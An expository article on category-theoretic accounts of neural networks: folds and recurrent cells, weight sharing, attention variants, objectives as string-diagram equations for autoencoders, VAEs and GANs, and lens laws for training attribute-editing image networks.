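Lists are the simplest example. Let $F(X) = 1 + A \times X$, where $1$ is a set with a single element and $+$ means "either one or the other". An algebra for the functor $F$ is a function $F(X) \to X$, with no equations to satisfy, since $F$ comes without an $\eta$ or a $\mu$. It amounts to a starting value $r_0$ in $X$ and a rule $r_1: A \times X \to X$ that combines a new item with an existing value. Lists of items from $A$ form such an algebra, with the empty list as the starting value and "attach to the front" as the rule. A homomorphism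 $f$ from lists to $X$ has to satisfy

$$f(\text{empty}) = r_0, \qquad f(\text{attach}(h, t)) = r_1(h, f(t)).$$

Programmers call such a function a fold. The two equations determine its value on every list of every length, so for given $r_0$ and $r_1$ there is exactly one homomorphism. (An endofunctor is a functor from a category to itself, so $F$ is one. Iterating it produces a monad with the same algebras, which brings lists back under the earlier definition.)

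The simplest recurrent neural network is a fold with a learned rule. The value in $X$ is the network's hidden state, and the rule is its cell. For example, the cell could be $r_1(h, s) = wh + us$, with $r_0 = 0$, $w = 1$ and $u = 0.5$. The fold processes the list $(1, 2, 4)$ from the last item to the first, so the state starts at 0, becomes 4, then $2 + 0.5 \cdot 4 = 4$, and finally $1 + 0.5 \cdot 4 = 3$. A practical cell uses vectors instead of these numbers and applies a nonlinear function, but the recursion is the same.

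Requiring an architecture to be a fold limits what it can compute. For example, a cell whose state is a single number, the average so far, cannot compute the average of a list, whatever its weights. The lists $(0)$ and $(0, 0)$ both have average 0, but attaching a 3 to the front gives averages of 1.5 and 1. The cell would have to produce both results from the same item and the same state. If the state holds a sum and a count instead, the cell can update both, and a further layer can divide the sum by the count.

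The cell in the example uses the same $w$ and $u$ for each item. Ordinary composition in Para collects parameters, so three uses of the cell would have three separate pairs of weights, and a fourth item would need a fourth pair. Gavranović and colleagues recover the sharing by treating Para as a 2-category, which has processes between processes as well as processes between types. In Para, the processes between processes are reparametrisations. A function $\rho: Q \to P$ turns a parametrised function $f(p, x)$ into $f(\rho(q), x)$. In the swap example, the reparametrisation $(a, b) \mapsto (a, b, b, a)$ turns the four-weight map into the two-weight map.

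For the recurrent network, one path around the square runs the fold on the tail of the list with parameter $p$ and then the cell with parameter $q$. The other runs the fold on the whole list with a single parameter. The paths have different parameter spaces, so they can't be equal, but they agree when the copy map $p \mapsto (p, p)$ supplies both parameters. A square that commutes up to a reparametrisation in one direction is called lax. The copy map is the same copying dot that adds up corrections in backpropagation, applied here to a parameter wire.

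Gavranović and colleagues prove that any lax algebra for a suitable monad on Para equips its parameter space with copying and deleting maps that obey the expected equations, so weight sharing follows from the definition. They also work through how a single cell generates the full recurrent network, and do the same for networks that process trees and for automata. The general statement that cells correspond exactly to the networks they generate remains a conjecture in their paper.

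Pugh, Grundy and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Neural Networks via Coherent Functors*, start from the shared weights instead of the symmetry. They prove that for any dense feed-forward architecture over floating-point numbers, and any finite list of constraints setting weights equal to each other or to given constants, there is a logical theory whose models are exactly the networks that satisfy the constraints. For the swap, the list would contain $w_{11} = w_{22}$ and $w_{12} = w_{21}$. They conclude that an architecture is a hypothesis about the structure of the data. On this view, the two-weight map fails on an asymmetric function because its hypothesis is false. Their theorem covers running a network but not training it. They would like to describe training as a Kan extension, a standard way of extending one functor along another, but they doubt that their current category has the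 right 2-morphisms.

### Fourteen kinds of attention

Convolutional and recurrent networks are fairly old. Most large language models now use the transformer, whose central component is attention. A text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes three vectors from each token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The output at position $i$ is an average of all the values, weighted by how similar each key is to the query at $i$:

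$$z_i = \sum_j \frac{\mathrm{sim}(q_i, k_j)}{\sum_{j'} \mathrm{sim}(q_i, k_{j'})}\, v_j.$$

The original transformer uses $\mathrm{sim}(x, y) = \exp(x \cdot y / \sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors. Researchers have since proposed many variants, and *On the Anatomy of Attention* (Khatri, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) develops string diagrams for comparing them.

Equations between diagrams are not enough for this comparison, since most variants compute different functions. Khatri and colleagues therefore treat each trainable box as a variable function, a network idealised as able to become any function of its type, and allow specialisation, which replaces such a box by a more structured composite of the same type. Their derivation of linear attention uses both kinds of step. They specialise the similarity to $\phi(x) \cdot \phi(y)$ for some function $\phi$, which changes what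 the network can compute. Then they rearrange the sums:

$$z_i = \frac{\phi(q_i)^{\mathsf T} \sum_j \phi(k_j) v_j^{\mathsf T}}{\phi(q_i)^{\mathsf T} \sum_j \phi(k_j)}.$$

Here $z_i$ is written as a row. The sums over $j$ no longer depend on $i$, so a program can compute them once and use them at every position. The work then grows linearly with the length of the text instead of quadratically. The output is unchanged because the rearrangement uses only the associativity of matrix multiplication.

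Khatri and colleagues also rewrite the attention mechanism of an earlier recurrent translation network into the transformer's. In one step, they rewire the diagram so that the input supplies the queries, a change that is neither an equation nor a specialisation. They offer the derivation as a plausible route and make no precise claim about how much each model can express.

Their experiment tests whether the wiring of attention affects performance. They chose five components: one that prepares the attention weights, one that applies them, the corresponding two for linear attention, and a small network that merges two streams of data. They listed every diagram that connects at most five of these, with repeats allowed, and has one input sequence and one output sequence. They discarded any diagram that was a chain of simpler ones. Where two diagrams were equivalent under a pair of rewrite rules,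 they kept the one with fewer components. Fourteen mechanisms remained, including standard and linear attention.

For each mechanism, they trained small transformers with one to five layers to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words. They measured perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A model choosing among 76 equally likely words would have a perplexity of 76. All fourteen mechanisms performed comparably. The gap between the best and the worst was smaller than the range a single mechanism covered as the researchers tuned its training settings, and they found no obvious connection between wiring and performance.

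Khatri and colleagues see two possible explanations. Any sufficiently expressive way of exchanging information between tokens may be enough, in which case popular accounts of why transformers work, which rely on the specific structure of attention, may be irrelevant. Alternatively, the structure may matter at a larger scale. One of the new mechanisms slightly outperformed standard attention, so searching through bigger diagrams might uncover a better one.

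The experiment can't separate these, and it is weak evidence that wiring is irrelevant in general. All the mechanisms contain some form of attention, and the models had only 35 words of context, which leaves little room for differences in how they handle long texts. A four-layer model with the slightly better mechanism reached a perplexity of 76.16, close to the 78.4 of an older recurrent network but far worse than the 20.5 that GPT-3 achieved without training on this collection. The diagrams were still useful, because without the rewrite rules the researchers would have had many more mechanisms to train, some of them redundant.

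### Formal languages for architectures

A diagram has to be precise about arrays before a computer can use it. Softmax, for example, turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. Applied to a table with $n$ rows and $m$ columns, it returns a table of the same size, but the operation's type does not show whether each row or each column adds up to 1. Extending an operation along further axes like this is called broadcasting. In *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms*, Abbott and Zardini (2026) define a category in which every operation specifies how it is broadcast. They implement it in matching Python and TypeScript packages, which draw diagrams and compile them to PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library. To show that the approach works for real systems, they use it to describe the entire architecture of the language model DeepSeek-V3.

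Their diagrams also support short proofs. Output $i$ of a convolution depends on the inputs at positions $i + k$, for a small range of $k$. Since $(i + t) + k = (i + k) + t$, a shift by $t$ can slide along the wire from one side of the convolution to the other, which proves that convolution is equivariant to shifts. Sliding fails for dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. Repeating an array after dropout gives identical copies, while repeating it before dropout gives copies with zeros in different places.

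In *The Topos of Transformer Networks*, Villani and McBurney (2024) suggest that transformers are higher-order reasoners, while networks built from linear maps and the function $\max(0, x)$ are first-order ones. They base this on the categories in which they place the two kinds of network. They factor attention into a map "choose", which uses the input to compute the coefficients of a linear map, and a map "eval", which applies that linear map to the same input. Networks built from linear maps and $\max(0, x)$ are piecewise linear, and Villani and McBurney place them in a category too small to contain this factorisation. They place transformers in a larger category, a topos, which has enough structure to interpret higher-order logic. Such logic can quantify over properties and functions as well as individuals.

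The factorisation is correct but not specific to attention. Squaring a number $x$ factors the same way, into choosing the map "multiply by $x$" and applying it to $x$. Squaring is not piecewise linear either, and few people would call it a higher-order reasoner. The logic is a property of the category that contains the function, so we can't infer anything from it about how a trained transformer reasons. The more modest suggestion, that engineers should try other layers whose weights depend on the input, does not depend on the claim about logic.

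### The dispute over practical payoff

Convolutional networks, recurrent networks and attention all existed before anyone derived them from monads or rewrote them as diagrams. Recovering them is good evidence that the definitions are right, but the position paper contains no experiments testing whether the theory also helps anyone build a better network. *Categorical Construction of Logically Verifiable Neural Architectures* (2025) calls for a move from descriptive to prescriptive design, arguing that constraint-based approaches specify properties such as equivariance but offer no systematic way to construct networks that have them. The construction was easy for the swap because it only took solving a few linear equations. Gavranović and colleagues acknowledge that geometric deep learning is useful only where people know how to solve such constraints.

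Much of the argument has been about the company Symbolica, which employed Gavranović and Lessard when they wrote the position paper. In a 2024 blog post, *Machine Learning Jobs for Category Theorists*, the mathematician John Baez reported that the investor Vinod Khosla had put 2 million dollars into Symbolica and then 30 million more, and that some category theorists were worried about hype. Gavranović and Lessard replied under the post that the company had started with a different method, which proved unviable, and had turned to categorical deep learning about five months earlier. They said that their hunches about applications had become viable research directions, that an engineering team had made independent progress on a text model, and that both developments had influenced the investors. The funding is therefore weak evidence about the theory.

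Gavranović gave a more specific defence in the same discussion, arguing that transformers can learn equivariance under group actions from data but fail on tasks that require structured recursion, the kind of computation that folds describe. If he is right, building the structure in should help most on tasks where geometric deep learning helps least. This prediction is testable, unlike the general claim that category theory finds robust patterns. A commenter in the forum discussion *Any thoughts on Symbolica?* doubted structured approaches, pointing out that they have a poor record on classification with messy boundaries, where bigger networks and plain gradient descent do well. The two views are compatible, since classifying photographs and executing a recursive program are very different tasks.

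In the April 2024 talk *Categorical Deep Learning*, Gavranović (2024) summed up the position paper as "less about CT [category theory], more about application". When a reader of the blog asked in June 2025 which concrete machine learning problems categories were solving, Baez answered that he thought category theory was better at solving abstract ones. Symbolica's undated web page *Neural + Symbolic* describes a proprietary categorical architecture for writing provably correct programs. The company gives no test results there and states that it has not yet solved general-purpose program synthesis and that success is not guaranteed. Other researchers are also proposing new designs, such as the transformers built on Kan extensions in Mahadevan's July 2026 ICML tutorial, *Unifying Attention and Diffusion with Kan Extension Transformers*.

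The clearest practical gain so far is in speed. The FlashAttention algorithm, released in 2022, five years after the transformer, computes ordinary attention much more efficiently on graphics processors. In 2025, Abbott and Zardini used diagrams to derive it step by step, and the same techniques have since led to new low-level algorithms for variants of attention. These algorithms compute a given function faster without changing what the network can learn.

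The most ambitious hope is for architectures that constrain how an agent behaves. CyberCat Institute's *Learning with Invariant Preferences* proposes networks that provably act on preferences chosen by the designer, whatever they learn, much as the two-weight map commutes with the swap whatever its weights. The institute presented this as a project seeking funding and named the main obstacle. An agent can act on its preferences only through its internal model of the world, so the guarantee would be no better than that model. The project would also have to start by working out how the preferences an agent acts on relate to the loss that training reduces.

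## How can an objective function be read as an equation between diagrams?

The swap equation for the two-weight map holds whatever the weights are. Most properties that engineers want from a network hold only for some weights, so they write an objective function and hope that training finds weights that do well on it. Fan and colleagues argue that the essential part of an objective function is also an equation, but one that training has to make true, and they draw its two sides as string diagrams. Their paper first appeared in July 2024, with a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

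### From a loss to an equation and back

In full, the training problem for an autoencoder is

$$\operatorname*{argmin}_{\theta_e,\,\theta_d}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}}\Big[\mathbf{D}\big(\mathrm{dec}_{\theta_d}(\mathrm{enc}_{\theta_e}(x)),\; x\big)\Big].$$

Here argmin asks for the weights that give the smallest value, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a data distribution $\mathcal{X}$, and the measure of distance, $\mathbf{D}$, is a statistical divergence, such as squared distance. Assume that it is never negative and that it equals zero only when its two arguments agree. Then the average is zero exactly when the decoder restores every data point (strictly speaking, all but a set of probability zero). Without the average, the divergence and the names of the weights, only an equation remains:

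```
data ──x──[ enc ]──code──[ dec ]──    =    data ──x──────────
```

In symbols this is $\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(x)) = x$. The diagram also shows the type of each wire, which the formula leaves out.

Fan and colleagues define an atomic task as a tuple $(f, g, \mathcal{X}, \mathfrak{p})$. The system $f$ and the specification $g$ are composite processes of the same type $X \to Y$, and training should make $f$ behave like $g$. The distribution $\mathcal{X}$ supplies the inputs, and $\mathfrak{p}$ lists the parameters that training may change. For the autoencoder, $f$ is the encoder followed by the decoder, $g$ is the do-nothing process, and $\mathfrak{p}$ contains both sets of weights.

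The last entry matters because freezing the decoder and training only the encoder changes the task but not the equation. In the two-weight example, freezing $b$ leaves at most one solution instead of infinitely many.

A compound task is a non-empty set of atomic tasks. To turn it back into a loss, one chooses a divergence $\mathbf{D}_i$ for each atomic task and a compound function that combines the results. This is usually a weighted sum,

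$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}_i}\big[\mathbf{D}_i(f_i(x),\, g_i(x))\big],$$

although the definition allows any differentiable function of the separate losses. Each network has its own objective function, which includes only the atomic tasks that may change its parameters. The two halves of an autoencoder share one equation, so this makes no difference to them, but it allows the framework to describe networks that are training against each other.

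If the equations have a common solution, the zero-loss solutions are the same for every choice of divergences and positive weights. If they have no common solution, these choices help determine which function has the lowest loss.

### Networks as unknown functions

The unknowns in these equations are functions. *Neural Alchemy*, a blog post by CyberCat Institute (2025), compares supervised learning to solving $1 + x = 2$, with a function in place of the number $x$. For the comparison to work, the network has to be able to represent any function, just as $x$ can be any number.

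Fan and colleagues turn this into a definition. A process $\Omega$ with parameters in $\mathfrak{p} = \mathbb{R}^n$ and inputs in $X$ is a variable function (they say "learner") if

$$\text{for every } f: X \to Y \text{ there is } \hat f \in \mathfrak{p} \text{ such that } \Omega(\hat f, x) = f(x) \text{ for all } x.$$

This is much stronger than the universal approximation theorem, which only promises to come close to $f$ on a bounded region. In fact, no continuous $\Omega$ with finitely many parameters satisfies it when the inputs and outputs are numbers. Suppose for simplicity that there is also just one parameter. Then $h(x) = \Omega(x, x) + 1$ is a continuous function, but it differs from $\Omega(p, x)$ at $x = p$, whatever $p$ is. So no parameter value produces $h$. (If there are more parameters, the same argument works with a continuous map from the inputs onto the parameter space.)

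The framework can still work despite this, because it only needs networks that can express solutions to its tasks. The definition is best read as a convenient fiction, and the blog post recommends pretending that the theorem is an axiom.

A variable function can be any function of its type, including a composite. This is the basis of specialisation, the kind of rewrite that Khatri and colleagues used to compare attention mechanisms. Adding a residual connection is a specialisation that excludes no functions, since $N(x) + x$ equals any desired $h(x)$ when $N(x) = h(x) - x$. Other specialisations exclude some functions. For example, the toy decoder $(bz, bz)$, a specialisation of a general decoder, can never return two different numbers.

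Formally, a diagram with variable functions is a diagram with typed holes, and specialisation fills a hole with any diagram of the right type. Every solution of a specialised task also solves the original task, so any property shared by all the original solutions also holds for the specialised ones. But a specialised task may have no solutions, as when the two-weight map had an asymmetric target.

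### Familiar objectives as equations

In classification, the data source supplies pairs $(d, l)$ of a data point and its label. The system applies a classifier to $d$ and deletes $l$, while the specification deletes $d$ and keeps $l$. Equating the two gives $\mathrm{cls}(d) = l$. Since labels may be continuous, the same diagram covers regression.

Real labels are often inconsistent. If a dataset contains the same image three times, with the labels 0, 0 and 1, no function satisfies the equation. Squared error is lowest when the network returns the mean, $\frac13$, while absolute error is lowest when it returns the median, 0. The best function therefore depends on the error measure, which the task doesn't specify.

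A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder with random codes, which people use to generate new data. Fan and colleagues derive it from an ordinary autoencoder in three steps:

1. Let the code be a pair $(\mu, \sigma)$, the mean and spread of a Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution.
2. Specialise the decoder, so that it first samples a point from this Gaussian and then applies a variable function to the point.
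3. Add the equation $\mathrm{enc}(x) = (0, 1)$, which pulls every code towards the standard Gaussian.

If the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how one probability distribution differs from another, the result is equivalent to the usual VAE.

The added equation illustrates what Fan and colleagues call a "legalistic" way of designing objectives, which is to look for solutions that satisfy the equations but defeat their purpose, and then add an equation to exclude them. With the reconstruction equation alone, the encoder could always output $\sigma = 0$, which removes the randomness. CyberCat Institute points out another loophole, where the spread is positive but the means are so far apart that codes for different inputs hardly ever overlap. In both cases, a point sampled from the standard Gaussian would probably fall where the decoder has had little or no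 training, so the VAE would be a poor generator.

However, the two equations can't both hold. If the encoder returns $(0, 1)$ for every input, the code contains no information about the input, so the decoder can't reconstruct it. Training therefore produces a compromise that depends on the weights in the loss.

A small example shows by how much. Let the data be 1 and $-1$, equally often. The encoder maps $x$ to a Gaussian with mean $mx$, for some $m \geq 0$, and spread 1, and the decoder multiplies the sampled point by a constant. With the best constant, the expected squared error is $1/(1 + m^2)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the standard Gaussian is $m^2/2$. If the added equation has weight $\beta$, the loss is

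$$\frac{1}{1 + m^2} + \frac{\beta m^2}{2}.$$

| Weight $\beta$ | Best $m$ | Remaining reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the encoder ignores its input. All three rows have the same pair of equations, so we can't tell from the task alone whether the trained VAE will be any good.

### Equations that contradict each other

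Sometimes nobody can write down an equation for the desired behaviour. CyberCat Institute gives the example of generating pictures of flowers, since there is no known formula that picks out the images that show flowers. A generative adversarial network (GAN) uses a second network in place of the missing formula. The generator $\mathrm{gen}$ turns random noise into images, and the discriminator $\mathrm{dsc}$ gives each image a number between 0 ("fake") and 1 ("real"). Fan and colleagues express the usual explanation, that the discriminator should tell real data from fake data and the generator should fool it, as three atomic tasks:

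| Equation | Inputs | Network that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{dsc}(x) = 1$ | real images $x$ | discriminator |
| $\mathrm{dsc}(\mathrm{gen}(n)) = 0$ | noise $n$ | discriminator |
| $\mathrm{dsc}(\mathrm{gen}(n)) = 1$ | noise $n$ | generator |

No pair of functions can make $\mathrm{dsc}(\mathrm{gen}(n))$ equal to both 0 and 1. A compound task can include both equations only because each one trains a different network.

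Even the discriminator's own equations conflict if the generator is perfect. The generated images then have the same distribution as the real ones, so the discriminator would have to return both 1 and 0 for the same images. With squared error and equal weights, the best it can do is return $\frac12$ every time. The perfect generator's loss is then $(\frac12 - 1)^2 = \frac14$, whereas a perfect autoencoder has zero loss.

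CycleGAN combines GANs with autoencoding. It translates between two collections of images, say summer and winter landscapes, without needing pictures of the same place in both seasons. One generator, $G_0$, turns summer into winter, and another, $G_1$, turns winter into summer. Each has its own discriminator. Two further equations require translation back and forth to restore the original:

$$G_1(G_0(x)) = x \text{ for summer images}, \qquad G_0(G_1(x)) = x \text{ for winter images}.$$

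Fan and colleagues read this as two GANs whose generators act as each other's decoders. From the equations, they infer that the generators should reversibly encode each collection in the other, which matches what CycleGANs do in practice.

The equations allow other translations, though. Suppose each generator changes the season and also flips the image from left to right. The two flips cancel, so both equations still hold. If mirror images are as common in the data as the originals, the discriminators can't detect the flip either.

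Fan and colleagues also describe an extreme case with four objects: a circle, a square, red and green. A network asked to translate shapes into colours while changing as little as possible could pair the circle with red and the square with green, or the other way round. Both pairings are reversible and produce the right set of colours. More examples of the same four objects wouldn't help, because nothing in the data favours either pairing.

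### Refinement, and a proof that two objectives agree

Writing objectives as equations lets us compare them algebraically before training. One task refines another if the processes in any perfect solution of the first can be composed into a perfect solution of the second. Two tasks are equivalent if each refines the other. For example, the CycleGAN equation for summer images refines autoencoding, since $G_0$ can serve as the encoder and $G_1$ as the decoder.

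The most substantial example in Fan and colleagues concerns energy minimisation, a general description of learning without labels. They take from earlier work the view that it covers principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most, and $k$-means, which sorts the data into $k$ clusters and represents each point by the centre of its cluster. For a data point $y$ and a code $z$, training minimises the average of

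$$\gamma\, \mathbf{E}_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathrm{enc}(y),\, z) + \mathbf{E}_{\mathrm{dec}}(y,\, \mathrm{dec}(z)).$$

The energy functions $\mathbf{E}_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{E}_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are never negative. They measure how far $z$ is from the encoder's output and how far the decoder's output is from $y$, and $\gamma$ is a constant that weights them. The task is called code-extracting if the codes come from the encoder itself. In that case, energy minimisation is equivalent to autoencoding. The proof has four steps:

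1. **Substitute the code.** Put $z = \mathrm{enc}(y)$, so that the reconstruction term compares $y$ with $\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(y))$. This step assumes that the encoder and decoder are deterministic, because it moves the encoder through a copying dot. The code must also belong to the same $y$. If $z$ and $y$ were drawn independently, the decoder would have to turn the code of one data point into another.
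2. **Split the sum.** At a perfect solution the total is zero. Neither energy can be negative, so if $\gamma$ is positive, both must be zero.
3. **Remove the energies.** Assume that an energy is zero only when its two arguments are equal, as with a distance. Zero reconstruction energy then gives $\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(y)) = y$, so energy minimisation refines autoencoding.
4. **Go back.** Start from $\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(y)) = y$ and apply the encoder to both sides, which gives $\mathrm{enc}(\mathrm{dec}(\mathrm{enc}(y))) = \mathrm{enc}(y)$. The equation for codes therefore follows from the equation for data. Equal arguments have zero energy, so the total is zero and autoencoding refines energy minimisation.

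Read literally, the formula for the objective makes the code term even weaker, because after the substitution the term compares $\mathrm{enc}(y)$ with itself and so is zero for any encoder. On either reading, the term adds nothing to what autoencoding already requires.

A further assumption is that a perfect solution exists, but PCA and $k$-means usually don't have one. With the data 0, 1 and 10 and two clusters, $k$-means puts the centres at 0.5 and 10, so it restores 0 as 0.5. No two-cluster code can restore all three numbers. If neither task has a perfect solution, the equivalence is only vacuously true, and people mostly use these methods to discard some detail.

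The equivalence may also fail for solutions that are nearly perfect. In the two-weight autoencoder, let $a = 1000$ and $b = 0.00101$, so that $ab = 1.01$. The autoencoder reconstructs the pair $(1, 1)$ as $(1.01, 1.01)$, an error of 0.01 in each number. But the original has code 1000 and the reconstruction has code 1010, so the code equation is off by 10. Applying the result to real training would require a bound on how much the encoder can magnify small differences.

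### Adversaries and partially perfectible tasks

The definition of refinement doesn't work for a GAN because the GAN's equations have no common solution. The claim that every solution can be turned into a solution of another task is then automatically true, so a GAN would count as refining every task, including unrelated ones such as playing chess.

Fan and colleagues respond by excluding some networks from the comparison. In a partially perfectible task, the modeller names the networks to exclude, such as the discriminators of a CycleGAN. Each atomic task may contain at most one excluded network, and the atomic tasks that contain none must be perfectly solvable. For CycleGAN, those tasks are the two equations for translating back and forth, which can be solved perfectly given suitable data.

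An optimal solution must then solve the perfectible tasks exactly. Also, on the tasks that involve excluded networks, no other choice of parameters for the remaining networks may have a better worst case over the parameters of the excluded networks. One partially perfectible task optimally refines another if its optimal solutions can be composed into optimal solutions of the other. If no networks are excluded, this is ordinary refinement.

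The worst case needs some care. A discriminator that returns 0 for everything, including real images, is the worst case for the equation $\mathrm{dsc}(\mathrm{gen}(n)) = 1$, and it makes all generators equally bad. The score must therefore also take account of how the discriminator does on real images. For instance, let the score be the discriminator's total squared error on real and generated images, and let the generator try to raise it. If an image $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in the data and $q(x)$ among the generated images, the best discriminator has error

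$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}.$$

This is at most $\frac12$, and it equals $\frac12$ only if $p$ and $q$ are the same. If the data consist of two equally common images, a generator that produces only one of them scores $\frac13$, while a generator that produces both equally often scores $\frac12$. The optimal generator therefore reproduces the data distribution.

Fan and colleagues assume that the divergences and the compound function have been chosen so that this property holds, rather than deriving it from the equations. They cite the original work on GANs for a choice that provably works. This is reasonable, but it brings back the details that the move from losses to tasks removed. An optimal solution also may not exist, because the generators that do best against the discriminators may violate the equations for translating back and forth.

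The repair doesn't help with the VAE, where the conflict involves no adversary. Both of the VAE's equations contain the encoder, so excluding the encoder would leave no equation that has to hold exactly. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they have mainly dealt with "static" groups of networks, which can in principle all reach zero loss. They count the added equation among the "dynamic" pressures that still need a fuller theory.

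### What a task can determine

Fan and colleagues argue that tasks determine model behaviour. In their view, choices of architecture, divergence and training data may be necessary to make training work but are not always relevant to understanding what the trained model does. They compare their approach to physics, where people also write equations to describe what they want to understand.

They describe deep learning to mathematicians as nonlinear representation theory. Ordinary representation theory takes an abstract group and searches for matrices that multiply in the same way. For example, a swap $s$ satisfies $ss = e$, so the matrix representing it must give the identity matrix when squared. A task likewise starts with abstract boxes called $\mathrm{enc}$ and $\mathrm{dec}$ and an equation between them, and gradient descent searches for functions that satisfy the equation. A perfect solution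 is a functor from the category generated by the boxes and equations to a category of actual functions.

Anything that follows from the equations is true of every perfect solution, so we can know it without inspecting the weights. For example, a perfect autoencoder must give different data points different codes, because if $x$ and $y$ had the same code, the decoder would return the same result for both, and $x$ and $y$ would be equal. But as in the two-weight example, the equations don't determine the codes themselves or the outputs for unfamiliar inputs.

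The designer also needs equations that capture the intended behaviour. Computer science already provides some. For example, a stack, which stores items and returns the latest one first, must satisfy $\mathrm{pop}(\mathrm{push}(s, x)) = (s, x)$. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that such characterisations are uncommon, and they expect no general method for translating ordinary-language descriptions into tasks. They propose collecting well-understood tasks and reusing them, as software engineers do with design patterns.

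CyberCat Institute goes further and suggests that people who study the internals of networks should instead specify the behaviour they want: "Why bother with the how when you can just declaratively specify the what?" Its main examples are a face editor trained from equations for reading and changing an attribute, and a program that searches for Nash equilibria, which are choices of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The institute drew this condition as a diagram and had the language model Gemini 2.5 turn it into code. The program adjusts each player's strategy to raise that player's payoff while holding the others' strategies fixed. The institute reports that it works, but not well beyond about seven players with seven actions each.

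The program is a good example of using a diagram to tell a programmer what to implement. But gradient steps may not find a solution even when the condition is correct. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Let $x$ and $y$ measure how strongly each player favours heads, from $-1$ to $1$, so that the expected payoffs are $xy$ and $-xy$. The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. If both players take plain gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, $x$ changes by $0.1y$ and $y$ by $-0.1x$. The distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5 per cent per step, so the point $(x, y)$ spirals outwards until $x$ or $y$ reaches $-1$ or $1$.

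The argument against studying internals also depends on being free to train a new model. Someone given a trained model has to work out from its behaviour which tasks, if any, it satisfies. Fan and colleagues describe this converse analysis as a theoretical gap in their framework.

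## What happened when image editors were trained from such equations?

Autoencoders and GANs existed long before anyone wrote them as equations between diagrams, so redescribing them can't show whether equations are a good way to specify something new. To test that, Fan and colleagues designed their own task and trained networks to edit one attribute of an image, such as the colour of a shape or whether a person is smiling, while leaving the rest unchanged. Leaving the rest unchanged is the hard part, because nobody has a complete list of what should stay the same when a face starts to smile, and few photographs come in pairs that differ only in the smile. The equations don't require such a list or such pairs.

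### Four equations from database theory

Databases pose a similar problem. Users often see only part of a database, called a view. Suppose a company's records contain every employee's office and salary, but the receptionist's view shows only the offices. When the receptionist corrects an office in the view, the system must work out what the full record should now contain. François Bancilhon and Nicolas Spyratos studied this view-update problem in 1981, and computer scientists have since collected laws that a sensible solution should obey.

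Fan and colleagues combine three of these laws with classification to define a task called a manipulator, which involves two networks. Let $D$ be the set of images and $A$ the set of the attribute's possible values. The network $\mathrm{get}: D \to A$ reads the attribute. The network $\mathrm{put}: D \times A \to D$ takes an image and a desired value and returns an edited image. Together, get and put have the types of a lens, and the aim of training is to make that lens lawful.

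| Name | Equation | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | $\mathrm{get}(d) = a$ for each labelled image $(d, a)$ | Reading an image gives its correct value. |
| PutGet | $\mathrm{get}(\mathrm{put}(d, a)) = a$ | Reading after writing gives the value just written. |
| GetPut | $\mathrm{put}(d, \mathrm{get}(d)) = d$ | Writing the value that an image already has changes nothing. |
| Undoability | $\mathrm{put}(\mathrm{put}(d, a), \mathrm{get}(d)) = d$ | Writing a new value and then the old one restores the image. |

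As a string diagram, Undoability looks like this:

```
a ─────────────[     ]
               [ put ]─────[     ]                 a ──●
d ──●──────────[     ]     [ put ]─────     =
    │                      [     ]                 d ────────────
    └────[ get ]───────────[     ]
```

On the left, the image splits at a copying dot so get can read the old value before put overwrites it. On the right, a dot deletes $a$, because the final image should not depend on which value was written in between.

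Each law excludes a different kind of useless editor. An editor that returns every image unchanged satisfies GetPut and Undoability but fails PutGet. One that ignores the input image and returns a fixed stock picture for each value satisfies PutGet but fails GetPut. If it used the stock picture only when the value had to change, it would also satisfy GetPut but fail Undoability, because the stock picture contains no trace of the original.

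Only Classify needs labels. For PutGet, training can pair any image with a randomly chosen value, and no part of the training requires examples of correct edits.

### Editors that satisfy the laws and still go wrong

In a database, a programmer writes put, which normally replaces one field and copies the others. An image has no separate field for a smile. A trained put can be any function that satisfies the equations, and Fan and colleagues give two examples that satisfy them in the wrong way.

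One editor changes the attribute as requested but also flips the image whenever the value changes. Suppose it turns a red square on the left into a green square on the right. The result is green, so PutGet holds. If the square is already green, the editor does nothing, so GetPut holds. Changing the square back to red flips it again, which restores the original, so Undoability also holds.

The other editor adds decorations that fool the classifier. For example, *put* could leave a red square red and draw a small mark in the corner that *get* classifies as "green". Classify doesn't prevent this because it tests *get* only on images from the dataset, and none of those have the mark. To undo the edit, *put* only has to erase the mark.

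Fan and colleagues offer two optional additions against such failures, which together give what they call a strong manipulator. One is another law from the study of lenses, PutPut:

$$\mathrm{put}(\mathrm{put}(d, a), b) = \mathrm{put}(d, b).$$

PutPut requires that writing $a$ and then $b$ give the same result as writing $b$ alone. Together with GetPut, this implies Undoability. If $b = \mathrm{get}(d)$, writing $b$ alone leaves $d$ unchanged, so writing $b$ after $a$ must restore $d$. PutPut also excludes the flipping editor if there are three colours, because going from red to green to blue flips the image twice and restores its original orientation, while going directly from red to blue flips it once.

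The decorating editor can satisfy PutPut by replacing one mark with another. The other addition addresses this editor by using a GAN discriminator, with put as the generator. Real images don't have the marks, so a good discriminator can classify the decorated ones as edits. According to Fan and colleagues, the additions make training harder in practice.

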